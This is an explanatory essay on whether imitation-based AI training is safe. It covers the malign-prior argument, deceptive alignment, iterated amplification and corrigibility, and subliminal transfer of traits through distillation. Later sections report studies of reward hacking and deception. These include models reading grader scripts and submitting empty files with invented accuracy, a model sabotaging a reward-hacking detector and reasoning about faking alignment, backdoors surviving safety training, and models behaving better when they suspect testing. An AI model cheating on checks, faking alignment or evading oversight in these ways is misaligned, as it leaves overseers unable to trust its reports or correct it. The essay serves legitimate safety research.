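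In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu explains the problem with a predictor of what a person will type next. A program could make this prediction by simulating her and her surroundings, by simulating the whole Earth, or by simulating the universe from the beginning and finding her in it. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. If that universe has very simple laws, this last program might be surprisingly short.

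The inhabitants would have a motive to broadcast accurate predictions of what people on Earth do. Doing so makes the predictor rely on the program that contains them. They can then broadcast a deliberate mistake at an important moment. The imitator copies it and does something no human would do, such as helping to build an AI that serves the inhabitants' interests.

Xu estimates how many bytes it would take to describe such a universe. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to a few simple rules, can support very complicated patterns. He guesses that its rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way to read off the output would take about 16 bytes, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Any program that correctly predicts an important decision on Earth needs about a million bytes, so describing the alien universe adds little to the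 total.

The inhabitants can also concentrate on the cases they care about, which are important decisions (perhaps one in a thousand) in universes where somebody uses a predictor that favours them (Xu guesses one in a million to one in a billion). Ignoring the rest saves 30 to 40 bits. But if the honest explanation were even 10 bytes (80 bits) shorter, it would still lead by at least 40 bits, making it at least about a trillion times more likely. The argument therefore needs a further saving, in describing where the data come from.

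Most places in a universe are inside a star or a cloud of dust, so it takes many bits to pick out one keyboard on one planet. Christiano suggested that such a large number of bits leaves room for reduction, since beings who look only for important decisions already know to look at planets with life. Cohen and Hutter think this is a mistake, because the beings also have to pick the right keyboard and are no more likely than anyone else to find it by chance. Cohen and Hutter compare three explanations of the same data.

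| Explanation | What the program has to describe |
|---|---|
| Earth alone | How Earth works, and where on Earth the data come from |
| A random important world | What makes a world important and open to influence, which such world Earth is, and where on it the data come from |
| Simulated beings | Beings who broadcast data from important worlds, which such world Earth is, and where on it the data come from |

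A program could use any method the beings use to choose worlds, without including the beings. Cohen and Hutter think leaving them out makes the explanation much simpler. They add that if the version with beings were simpler, people should believe it about their own lives too.

A defender can reply that the program containing the beings doesn't have to describe them, because they evolve from the simple laws of their universe, and so does their interest in important worlds. A program without them has to contain an explicit definition of "important and open to influence", which could be long. Cohen and Hutter answer that intelligent beings wouldn't necessarily try this, since it takes a lot of resources and they could never check whether it had worked. In the debate under Cohen's 2021 post *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, one reply was that the beings could save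 resources by making the attempt only 1% of the time, which loses them about 7 bits. Nobody has written either program, and the disagreement is over which would be shorter.

Wyeth, whose emulation of one person depends on safe imitation, used to reject Christiano's argument and now partly accepts it. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he says that the ideal predictor doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the world it is predicting. Its actual situation would therefore be surprising, and it might favour radical explanations. He still lists many obstacles. The other universe has to be simple and evolve life fairly early, and its inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and care greatly about influencing other universes. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

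No real system can use the universal prior, because no computer can calculate it. The blogger nostalgebraist asked in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) how the beings could plan to influence something they can't calculate either. If they target a practical approximation, it will probably penalise slow programs, and a program that simulates a universe full of other simulations is very slow. One commenter replied by analogy that an expert advising a government can guess what will make officials trust her without building a copy of the government.

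Neural networks do a limited amount of calculation for each prediction, so a language model can't simulate a universe to predict the next word. This limit rules out the literal version of the threat. One reviewer of Xu's post argued that a version remains for any AI that prefers simple explanations and reasons well enough to consider where its observations come from, because it could conclude that simulators produce them and guess what the simulators want. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi makes the related point that the universal prior isn't essential to the argument.

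The cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2021 offers some protection here, because it asks the demonstrator when its plausible models disagree. A model containing hostile beings would have to disagree with the true model when those beings made their deliberate mistake, so the imitator would ask the demonstrator at that point. This works as long as the true model is still among those the imitator considers plausible.

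### Imitating well in order to stop later

In 2019, Hubinger and four co-authors described how training might produce an inner optimiser, a part of a model that searches for ways to reach a goal. If that goal isn't the intended one, and the inner optimiser can predict that training will change it whenever it behaves badly, it has a reason to behave well until training ends and pursue its own goal afterwards. This behaviour is called deceptive alignment, and it doesn't require other universes.

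Cohen and Hutter compare two models that imitate a person. The first simulates what the person would do and outputs the result. The second contains an inner optimiser that correctly represents itself as part of a program in training. It also simulates the person and outputs the result, but does so in order that training won't change its parameters. It stops imitating the person once the developers release the model. Both models score equally well in training, so the developers can't use the score to tell which one they have.

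Cohen and Hutter first object that the 2019 paper uses examples involving RL and claims only that deceptive alignment could happen. An RL agent trained over many steps can earn more reward later by acting differently now, whereas an imitator gets a separate score for each prediction.

Cohen and Hutter then question whether the inner optimiser would have the beliefs it needs to deceive anyone. It would have to see itself as lasting from one training example to the next and one day affecting the outside world, but nothing in its task requires this. It could treat each prediction as a complete world that ends when the calculation does. Even complete knowledge of physics wouldn't imply that a particular future program is "itself", and they say a planner doesn't need a view on this.

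Cohen and Hutter's claim that deception requires a lot of extra complexity was probably more convincing before language models. People have since written at length about how developers train such models and what happens when they release them, and an imitator has to learn these facts to predict that text. Knowing how language models work is still different from planning on the assumption of being one, but the claim is weaker once a model contains all the facts that a deceptive planner needs.

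Their other objection is that training would destroy the deceptive inner optimiser. During training, its only useful job is to approve the simulation of the person every time, which Cohen and Hutter say requires no intelligence. Training should therefore replace it with a fixed "yes", or turn its parameters to something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. If the same parameters both simulate the person and decide whether to approve the result, they should lose the second ability through lack of use. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If its developers stop training it on recordings, it will slowly lose the ability to name the artists.

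A small calculation shows how strong this pressure might be. Suppose the simulation gives the recorded action probability $p$, the inner optimiser would rather do something else, and it approves the simulation with probability $g$. The model then gives the recorded action probability $gp$. Networks usually produce a number like $g$ by passing an internal value $z$ through a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. With the standard choice of function,

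$$\frac{\partial \log(gp)}{\partial z} = 1 - g.$$

The push towards more approval falls from 0.5 when the inner optimiser approves half the time to 0.001 when it approves 99.9% of the time. Training quickly teaches it to approve, and then has little further effect on it through this route. The inner optimiser would still lose its parameters if the network needed them for something else, but a large network may have enough for both.

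Cohen and Hutter don't regard this objection as conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network and nobody knows what future AI will look like. There is also some evidence against quick decay. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and further fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour often failed to remove the misbehaviour. This suggests that a deceiver might survive training, but it is little evidence about whether training would create one, because the researchers had put the misbehaviour there themselves.

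When two models behave identically in training, the learning method's inductive biases (its built-in preferences among solutions that fit the data equally well) determine which one the developers get. Cohen and Hutter expect any commonly used bias to favour the fixed "yes". *How likely are malign priors over objectives* accepts that researchers don't understand these biases well. That makes it hard to be very confident in either side, although those who defend the deceptive alignment argument still have to explain why imitation would produce a deceiver.

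### Accurate imitations of people who aren't safe

Even if all six arguments fail, an accurate imitation is only as safe as the person would be in its position. One reader of Cohen and Hutter's paper objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so the fact that nobody has done it is little evidence of what people would do with the ability. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. Another reader thought people lose interest in power as they gain it. This reader argued that somebody with $10 million usually invests it safely instead of risking it to become far richer, and that a good imitator would do the same.

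The objection matters for Cohen's own 2019 plan, in which fast imitations would police the world and might form a single power that controls it. No human has ever held that much power, so the fact that no human has taken control doesn't show that imitations would be safe if their operators gave it to them. The argument then depends entirely on the claim that very few people would let humanity die out. That claim is plausible, but it does not rule out tyranny.

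Dai wrote in 2018 that AI designers shouldn't start by assuming people are safe, because people have many of the same problems as AI systems. Just as a machine can fail in situations unlike its training data, people's values developed in a narrow range of circumstances and may not hold up under enormous power or very fast change. A clever enough argument might talk someone out of a value she would have kept if she had thought longer. An AI that looks for things people enjoy might find something far more addictive than today's video games.

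The word "accurate" is also a problem, because the record doesn't show what the demonstrators would do with great power if they never held it. Two imitators could match the record equally well and still behave very differently with that power. Cohen and Hutter rely on an imitator being hard to tell from a person, but in this case there is no such person to compare it with.

Dai suggested that an emulated person could be safer than a real one if she were kept in familiar, supportive surroundings, with company and no contact with powerful manipulators. The operators can choose everything that an emulated person sees, which they can't do for a real person. This approach would suit imitations that do research better than ones that monitor the world's computers, because monitoring would expose them to the people who want to manipulate them.

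AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in 2019 that it is risky for an AI to contain detailed models of people at all. If a system that knows nothing about people designs a bridge, an engineer's approval is independent evidence that the design is good. If the system has a good model of engineers, it may have found a design that engineers like for the wrong reasons, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that the goals of a modelled person could come to guide the whole system, and that a detailed enough model might itself be able to suffer. They wanted more research on AI without such models, for example AI that works only on technical problems.

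An imitator needs models of people, since its whole purpose is to imitate them. The point about independent checks applies less to a plain imitator than to a system trained for approval, because plain imitation doesn't select answers for how convincing they are. But the imitator does learn how people persuade one another, and it will use those methods when the person it imitates would.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues objected to imitation in a paper that proposed a "Scientist AI" as a safer alternative to AI agents. People want to stay alive and sometimes lie to protect themselves. A system that imitates them can acquire both tendencies, which could become more dangerous if the system is more capable than a person.

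Accurate imitations of humans could also become more dangerous in large numbers. Suppose one employee in a thousand would sabotage the person hired to replace her. A company with 200 employees probably has no such person, and a company with a few can usually cope. An operator who runs a million accurate imitations of such employees and announces a newer model to replace them should expect about a thousand saboteurs. Human saboteurs seldom act at the same time, but these imitations would all receive the same announcement and could work together.

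This doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter, who claim only that imitators probably won't cause extinction. Human societies have always included people who lie to protect themselves, and have survived. But those societies depend on the fact that nobody can make a million copies of herself.

Bengio and colleagues propose a system that would explain and predict the world without acting in it. It would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence of what somebody wrote, not as behaviour to reproduce, so it could predict that an employee would lie without lying itself. But it would still be a very capable predictor, so Yudkowsky's argument about goals inside a question-answering system would apply to it as much as to an imitator.

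## Does safety survive repeated amplification?

Even if one accurate imitation of a trustworthy person is safe, iterated amplification needs that safety to last through every round.

The argument that it can is inductive. The first overseer is a person the developers trust. Amplification gives her helpers that are as trustworthy as she is, so the team should be trustworthy too. Distillation then produces a model that behaves like the team, and copies of this model become the next helpers:

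$$X_n \text{ safe} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Amplify}^H(X_n) \text{ safe} \;\Rightarrow\; X_{n+1} \text{ safe}.$$

Christiano wants a model that is safe in a narrow sense: it tries to do what its user wants and never sets out to do something catastrophic. Such a model could still cause a catastrophe by mistake, and his scheme isn't designed to prevent that.

In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique that attacked both steps, and Christiano answered it point by point.

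### Can a team want something that no member wants?

Yudkowsky imagined training good people to carry out a computer's operations by hand. Each person reads a symbol, follows a rule and writes another symbol. Together they could run a hostile AI, and their good character would make no difference because none of them would know what the program was doing.

Yudkowsky feared that the helpers in a tree wouldn't understand what the tree as a whole was doing. Suppose each helper starts out knowing basic arithmetic, works for one day, and can learn algebra by the evening, but the tree has to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He couldn't see how the tree would do so unless the helpers blindly carried out the steps of some larger procedure. No helper could then judge whether the tree was using the method for good or ill.

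Christiano replied that he had never claimed a system made of safe parts must be safe. In his view, systems become dangerous when some process inside them searches hard for the wrong thing. He hopes to start with weak agents that contain no such process and combine them without creating one. But he agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful search together.

This could happen in ordinary work. Suppose a planner asks for a transit scheme summary that the city council will approve. A thousand helpers each write a draft, and others estimate how the council would vote on each one. A few drafts happen to leave out the risk of flooding, and these get the most predicted votes. The planner receives a misleading summary, though every helper answered honestly and nobody wanted to deceive the council. She could have asked another helper to check the draft for omissions, but only if she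 had thought of it.

Christiano thought the disagreement was about whether people can divide up hard thinking, and hoped to settle it by experiment. Experiments on factored cognition have so far mostly tested whether groups reach correct answers, so they provide little evidence about whether groups drift towards aims that their members don't share.

### Getting what was asked for and nothing else

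Yudkowsky's challenge to the distillation step starts from a problem with RL. Developers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube. But a program that also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals would get the same score as one that only solves the cube. Rewarding X and only X is much harder than rewarding X, which is easy, because developers would have to recognise every unwanted extra.

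An exact imitation of a person would avoid this problem, since its output would have no properties that the person's own output lacks. Yudkowsky thought this was the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach, but he wanted to know how quickly the protection disappears as the imitation gets less exact. He thought this depended on the kind of error. A model that behaved just like the person but was slightly less intelligent would be nearly as safe as the person, while one that merely seemed human to human judges would offer no protection against added properties that people can't detect.

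He also thought that a learner able to imitate people accurately would be dangerously capable, partly because predicting a person can be harder than being one. Developers would then need a way to control a dangerous AI before the first round of amplification.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation would solve the problem, but he didn't expect anyone to achieve it. He aimed instead for imitations whose errors make them less competent without giving them harmful aims. He proposed that a smarter overseer inspect how each model reaches its answers, and that developers look for the situations in which a model is most likely to behave terribly. He called both tasks hard, and said that a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

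Christiano's earlier idea was to train many different predictors and consult a person wherever they disagreed, much as Cohen's cautious imitator does. Yudkowsky calculated that with a million predictors, developers might need 14 million samples of human behaviour, each taking a person a day to produce. Christiano guessed that better mathematics could reduce this to a small fixed number of samples for each bad predictor. He accepted that making the system a million times slower would be fatal, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. By then he had already become pessimistic about large collections of predictors.

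### How small losses add up

Neither man gave a figure for the chance that one round preserves safety. Suppose it is 98%, the rounds are independent, and a model that has become unsafe never becomes safe again. The chance that the model is still safe after $n$ rounds is then $0.98^n$.

| Rounds | Chance of still being safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |

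For a system to have a 95% chance of still being safe after 20 rounds of amplification, each round would need to preserve safety with a probability of about 99.7%. It would be hard to show by testing that any round is that reliable.

Christiano is optimistic mainly because he rejects the assumption that safety, once lost, never returns. In 2017 he argued that developers should aim for corrigibility, by which he meant a broad disposition to accept and assist correction. A corrigible model lets its overseer switch it off, doesn't mislead her, and helps her notice its mistakes.

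Christiano contrasts this with a model that has learned a slightly wrong version of a person's long-term values. Resisting her would serve the values it learned, because she would change them if she could. A corrigible model that has learned her preferences only roughly still predicts that she would like it to learn them better. It therefore helps her to improve it, and if it designs a successor, it tries to make the successor corrigible as well. Christiano calls this a "basin of attraction", meaning that small departures from corrigibility tend to shrink.

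The difference matters a great deal over many rounds. Let $e_n$ measure how far the model has drifted by round $n$, and suppose each round adds one unit of new error:

$$e_{n+1} = c\,e_n + 1, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

If old errors persist unchanged, $c = 1$ and the drift after 20 rounds is 20. If each round corrects half of the existing error, $c = 0.5$ and the drift never reaches 2. If errors make later overseers worse at their job, $c$ could be 1.1, which would give a drift of about 57 after 20 rounds. Christiano's argument requires $c$ to be below 1 and the model to start close enough to corrigibility for correction to work.

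Critics doubt that corrigibility corrects itself like this. Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, distinguishes Christiano's version of corrigibility from the original. In the original, engineers who can still modify an AI may be able to fix its other faults, but nothing corrects a fault in the AI's willingness to accept changes.

Another critic told a story in which an AI that helps one person becomes fond of another. It decides to keep helping the first person unless he tries to hurt the second, which seems harmless because he probably never will. But the AI is no longer fully corrigible, and it doesn't see this as a problem to correct. The critic admitted that a made-up story about a humanlike AI is weak evidence, and said the same of the argument for the basin.

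Christiano himself says learned corrigibility can't protect against every failure of learning. A model that accepts correction in familiar situations may still not accept it in a strange one.

### Voting against occasional failures

A larger team also has more members who can fail. If each of ten helpers has a 1% chance of sabotaging the result, and one saboteur is enough, the team fails almost 10% of the time. In the tree of 121 calls, a failure rate of 0.1% per call would ruin about 11% of the answers.

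Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several mostly reliable copies into a more reliable group. In the simplest case, three copies answer a yes-or-no question and the majority wins. If each is wrong with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

For $p = 10\%$ this is 2.8%. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to "watch the world burn", and hopes that a group of copies would feel it on only one day in a billion. By the formula, a vote of three would fail on only about three days in a trillion.

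But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose every copy gets the same 8% of questions wrong, and independent errors make up the rest of the 10% error rate. The vote then lowers the error rate only to about 8.1%.

Most real tasks also lack a single correct answer that all honest copies would give. In Christiano's design, three copies discuss a problem, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals to approve. If one copy is hostile, the other two have to recognise each other's proposals as better than the hostile one. If a copy chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't tell which are good, no amount of voting reduces the error rate below 1%.

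Plans with several steps are harder, because the first action may make sense only to the copy that thought of it. The copies therefore have to agree on a whole plan that any of them could continue. They also need roughly equal abilities, since a hostile copy much cleverer than the others could probably persuade them to agree with it. Arguing also takes time that the copies could have spent on the problem.

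Voting therefore has to remove more errors than amplification adds. Suppose a team has ten helpers, each helper is a majority vote of three, and one wrong majority ruins the team's answer. For small $p$, the team's failure rate is roughly $10 \times 3p^2 = 30p^2$, which is lower than $p$ only if $p$ is below about 3%. A model that fails 1% of the time would lead to a team that fails 0.3% of the time, so the next model could be more reliable. A model that fails 5% of the time would lead to a team that fails 7% of the time, and the failure rate would rise with each round.

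### Inputs that fool every copy

Voting among copies doesn't help against an input that makes every copy fail. Christiano calls reducing this danger security amplification. It aims to make bad inputs harder to find. If someone is looking for them, how hard they are to find matters more than how common they are.

In 2016 he suggested that no helper should see the whole input. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it reads a particular three-word phrase. One helper could see only the first word, and another could see only a description of what the sentence means. The attacker would then have to get the helpers to produce the phrase themselves, which is harder if they vary their wording at random. If the input were a dangerously persuasive argument, the helpers would judge each step separately, so that none of them would feel the force of the whole argument.

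Christiano wasn't sure that a team could understand an argument this way, and he later added that the method can't work by itself. One objection is that a team of helpers who follow simple instructions can easily become able to run any program. An attacker could then give them a program as input, and they would run it one harmless-looking step at a time, like the good people in Yudkowsky's example who run a computer by hand.

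Dividing a task into smaller pieces also leaves each helper with less context, as it did for Ought's judges, so a division that protects helpers from manipulation may also stop them from noticing manipulation when it happens.

### Inspecting each new model

Developers could also check every model before it becomes a helper. In the version Hubinger calls imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, the person and her helpers inspect the new model whenever the developers are about to change what it imitates. They look at its internal workings and search for inputs that make it behave deceptively or catastrophically.

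The inspectors have a clear advantage because they are always at least as strong as any team the model has learned to imitate. But Hubinger points out that the model may become stronger than its teachers if it finds a much more compact way to do what they do, and that the method would take too many resources to be practical if it never found one. Even a weaker model might be able to hide its deception from stronger inspectors, depending on how good their tools are.

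The inspections have to start early and happen often, because a model that has begun to deceive has a reason to hide it. If a deceptive model passes, its copies help with the next inspection, so the chance of catching a problem could fall sharply after the first failure.

Hubinger suggests that inspectors check whether the model is myopic, because this would be easier to verify than the absence of deception. A myopic model chooses an answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and ignores the answer's effects, so it has no reason to behave well now for the sake of a later opportunity. A model that chose answers for their effects might, for example, give simpler and less useful ones to make the person consulting it easier to predict.

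The scheme can also fail by being so strict that no model ever passes, which may happen if training doesn't naturally produce models that people can understand. In a related proposal, the developers add the team's estimate of the danger to the training objective as a penalty. This puts direct pressure on the model to be safe, though it could presumably also lower the estimate by becoming harder to inspect.

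### What distillation passes on

The inductive argument assumes that a model trained on a team's good answers learns little beyond what those answers show. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an exception called subliminal learning. They told a language model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed anything that referred to owls. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these numbers, began to name owls as its favourite animal. Models trained on a misaligned model's numbers, code or reasoning also picked up harmful behaviour.

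A simplified calculation shows why this can happen when both models start from the same parameters, $\theta_0$. Suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\delta$ to those parameters. On any input, its output differs from the original model's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ records how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error, its parameters change by about $\eta J^\top J \delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

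$$\delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \delta) = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher's trait, whether the inputs concern owls or numbers. But the calculation doesn't show that the student moves far enough toward it for anyone to notice.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced effects like the owl preference to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts the teacher's activity in that direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher, its numbers passed on almost none of the preference. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, adding the shift directly to the model produced no preference, and the students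 didn't acquire one either.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small set of new parameters and trains only those, which takes less compute than changing all the old ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute this because they also found the effect in a small model when they trained all of its parameters.

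They also tested whether the teacher and student must be the same model. In each comparison, they trained many students under different settings and measured the share that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group did. They estimated that chance alone would rarely produce a share above about 4%.

| Student compared with teacher | Students above every control | Median rise in probability of naming the animal, among those students |
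|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, data in another order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Preferences can therefore pass between different models, but usually much more weakly than between models trained from the same starting point. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) likewise finds substantially weaker transfer across models. The stronger transfer is a problem for iterated amplification, because the cheapest way to run it is to train each new model from the same starting point as its helpers.

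Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied a preference that, unlike a preference for owls, is harmful. They trained one version of a 32-billion-parameter model to accept risks of harm to people when this helped it reach a business goal, and another version to avoid such risks. Both versions then answered ordinary questions in science and other subjects, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They trained smaller models on these answers, then gave the smaller models business decisions in which the profitable choice might hurt somebody.

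| Model | Avoids harm after the harm-accepting teacher | Avoids harm after the harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The teachers themselves | 25% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 59% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28% | 52% |

Most of the difference between the teachers carried over to students built on other base models, even though every answer the students learned from was correct and none concerned safety. Part of the signal was in the roughly 2% of words where the two teachers would have chosen differently. When Tang and Yen left these words out of training, the gap shrank by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the gap. The results were less consistent for a second family of teachers. The students' willingness to carry out openly harmful requests didn't follow the teacher's disposition.

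An overseer who reads the training data would find nothing wrong with such answers. Later safety training on people's preferences made the students avoid harm more often, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less than a student of the original model did.

Letting the student write its own text does not help either. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026), a misaligned teacher only scored the words that a student chose, and the student became more misaligned than when it copied the teacher's answers. DeepSeek trains its final student model in a similar way.

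These results count against the distillation step only if something has already gone wrong. If the team is trustworthy, the same process could help keep the next model trustworthy, and Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher could restore a misaligned student. But a bad disposition that enters in round five can reach round six through answers that are all correct. In Christiano's original scheme, a person writes the final answer, which might weaken the signal, though none of these experiments tested this. Any protection would be smaller in practice, since he and his co-authors expect a model to replace the person on most training questions.

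*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to look for such traits without knowing in advance what they are. The researchers fine-tune the same starting model on several sets of data from one teacher and compare the resulting changes to its parameters. Training on mathematics should change the model differently from training on history, but a hidden trait should push it in almost the same direction each time. A team's answers already cover many subjects, so developers could run this comparison after every round. They would still have to work out whether the shared direction was the honesty they wanted to preserve or an unintended trait.

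## Is reinforcement learning more dangerous in practice?

Distillation can pass on a bad disposition only if the original model already has it. Steven Byrnes, who doubts that imitators can keep learning as people do, thinks RL is much more likely to be the source. In *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that pretraining on human text is safer than RL, and that the more of a model's ability comes from RL, the less reassuring its good behaviour is.

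In his early 2026 essay about artificial superintelligence, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes starts by asking why a capable AI acts as it does. Random actions almost never add up to a working plan, so a system that carries one out must have some way of choosing its actions. Byrnes names two ways that work in practice. The system can copy what skilled people do, or it can search for actions that bring about some result, which he calls consequentialism.

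Pretraining copies people directly. If the next word in a text is "sorry", the model learns to write "sorry". A person who hears an apology learns that somebody apologised, but only apologises herself if she wants to. The model copies the word without that step of wanting to, so Byrnes thinks people can judge its kindness much as they judge one another's. Kindness copied from human writing usually isn't a cover for a plot, because most kindness in that writing isn't.

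RL on checked results reinforces any behavior that passes the check. Byrnes says that such algorithms turn harmless aims into ruthless ones, so that "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He doesn't expect RL from human feedback to prevent this. Raters can mark down rudeness and nonsense, but they can't tell a kind model from one that is kind only until it would gain from betrayal. He expects RL on results to make this conditional kindness more common, though nobody has measured how common it is.

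Byrnes is worried about future systems that learn mainly by RL, and about language models trained with far more RL than today's. He doesn't think today's language models are secretly plotting.

### How much of a model comes from RL?

Byrnes estimates that 99% of language models' skilled behaviour comes from imitation. He illustrates this with a partly invented example, the chance that a model writes a correct proof of a difficult theorem. The last column of the table shows how many times that chance has to double at each stage.

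| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 1 in $10^{50}$ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After RL from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 95% of the doublings, a little less than Byrnes's figure. He concludes that later training mostly favours some of the model's existing patterns of behaviour over others. He also thinks RL changes the parameters much less than pretraining does, because most of RL's computation goes into generating attempts.

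But a few doublings can do a lot of harm. The two RL stages in the example make a correct proof 300 times more likely. If the pretrained model cheated once in 300 attempts, and RL reinforced cheating as strongly as it reinforces the proof, the model would cheat almost every time. Even if Byrnes is right about where a model's abilities come from, RL could still determine how the model uses them.

### Cheating after different kinds of training

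*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested how often 13 models cheat when an honest solution is available. The models worked with files and ran code, and each task had shortcuts. One task was to prepare data, train a small prediction program and report its accuracy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never opened the trained program, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

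Thaman gave each model 40 task instances, plus a set of longer chains of tasks, and used logs of its actions to detect cheating. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
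| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero are the most useful pair to compare because they share the same pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by RL alone, and R1-Zero cheated about 23 times as often. This fits Byrnes's view, but the models differ in more than RL. R1-Zero never saw those examples, and V3 also had some RL. Thaman calls the result strong evidence of an association, not a test of RL by itself.

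Greater ability doesn't explain the pattern either. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 cheated on the standard ones. Anthropic also uses RL, as one part of a broader training process, so a model can go through RL and still cheat very little.

All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions, which took more work to solve honestly but had the same shortcuts. The way RL assigns credit could encourage this. In DeepSeek's method, a passing attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 if four of the 16 attempts at a problem pass, but about 3.9 if it is the only one, so training reinforces it more than twice as strongly. If the problem is too hard to solve honestly, the only passing attempt probably cheated.

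Better tests greatly reduce cheating. When Thaman restricted access to files and checked each step more strictly, cheating across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a similar precaution during training. Agents meant to repair software had been finding and copying the published fix. The developers had another agent search the training tasks for such loopholes, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until it found no more.

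A more capable model may find loopholes in its reward that earlier models missed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of local bugs, because models can now reason about how developers evaluate them. Loopholes are also harder to close when the reward comes from another model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a reward model for helpfulness led to answers that scored well but didn't match what people preferred, and that performance on complex reasoning could suffer.

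### From cheating to sabotage

Cheating on a programming test does limited harm by itself. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it can lead to much worse behaviour. Their experiment had three stages:

1. They gave a pretrained model extra documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass.
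2. They trained it by RL on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training runs, choosing tasks that they knew had loopholes.
3. They tested it in situations that had nothing to do with passing those tasks.

The model learned to cheat, and its scores for other kinds of misconduct rose sharply at the same point in training. When asked to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its answers about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Training on human ratings of ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

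These results show that rewarding one narrow kind of cheating can produce misconduct that nobody rewarded. But the researchers had told the model how to cheat and given it tasks where cheating worked, so the rates don't measure how often this would happen by accident.

RL may also make misconduct harder to measure. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a study published in September 2025. During one experimental RL run, the model's reasoning mentioned more and more often that it might be in a test. The study also found that models behave better when they believe they are being tested. Low cheating rates in tests, including the zeros in Thaman's results, are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour outside them.

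### GPT-5.6 Sol and the attack on Hugging Face

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reports that it caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

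METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

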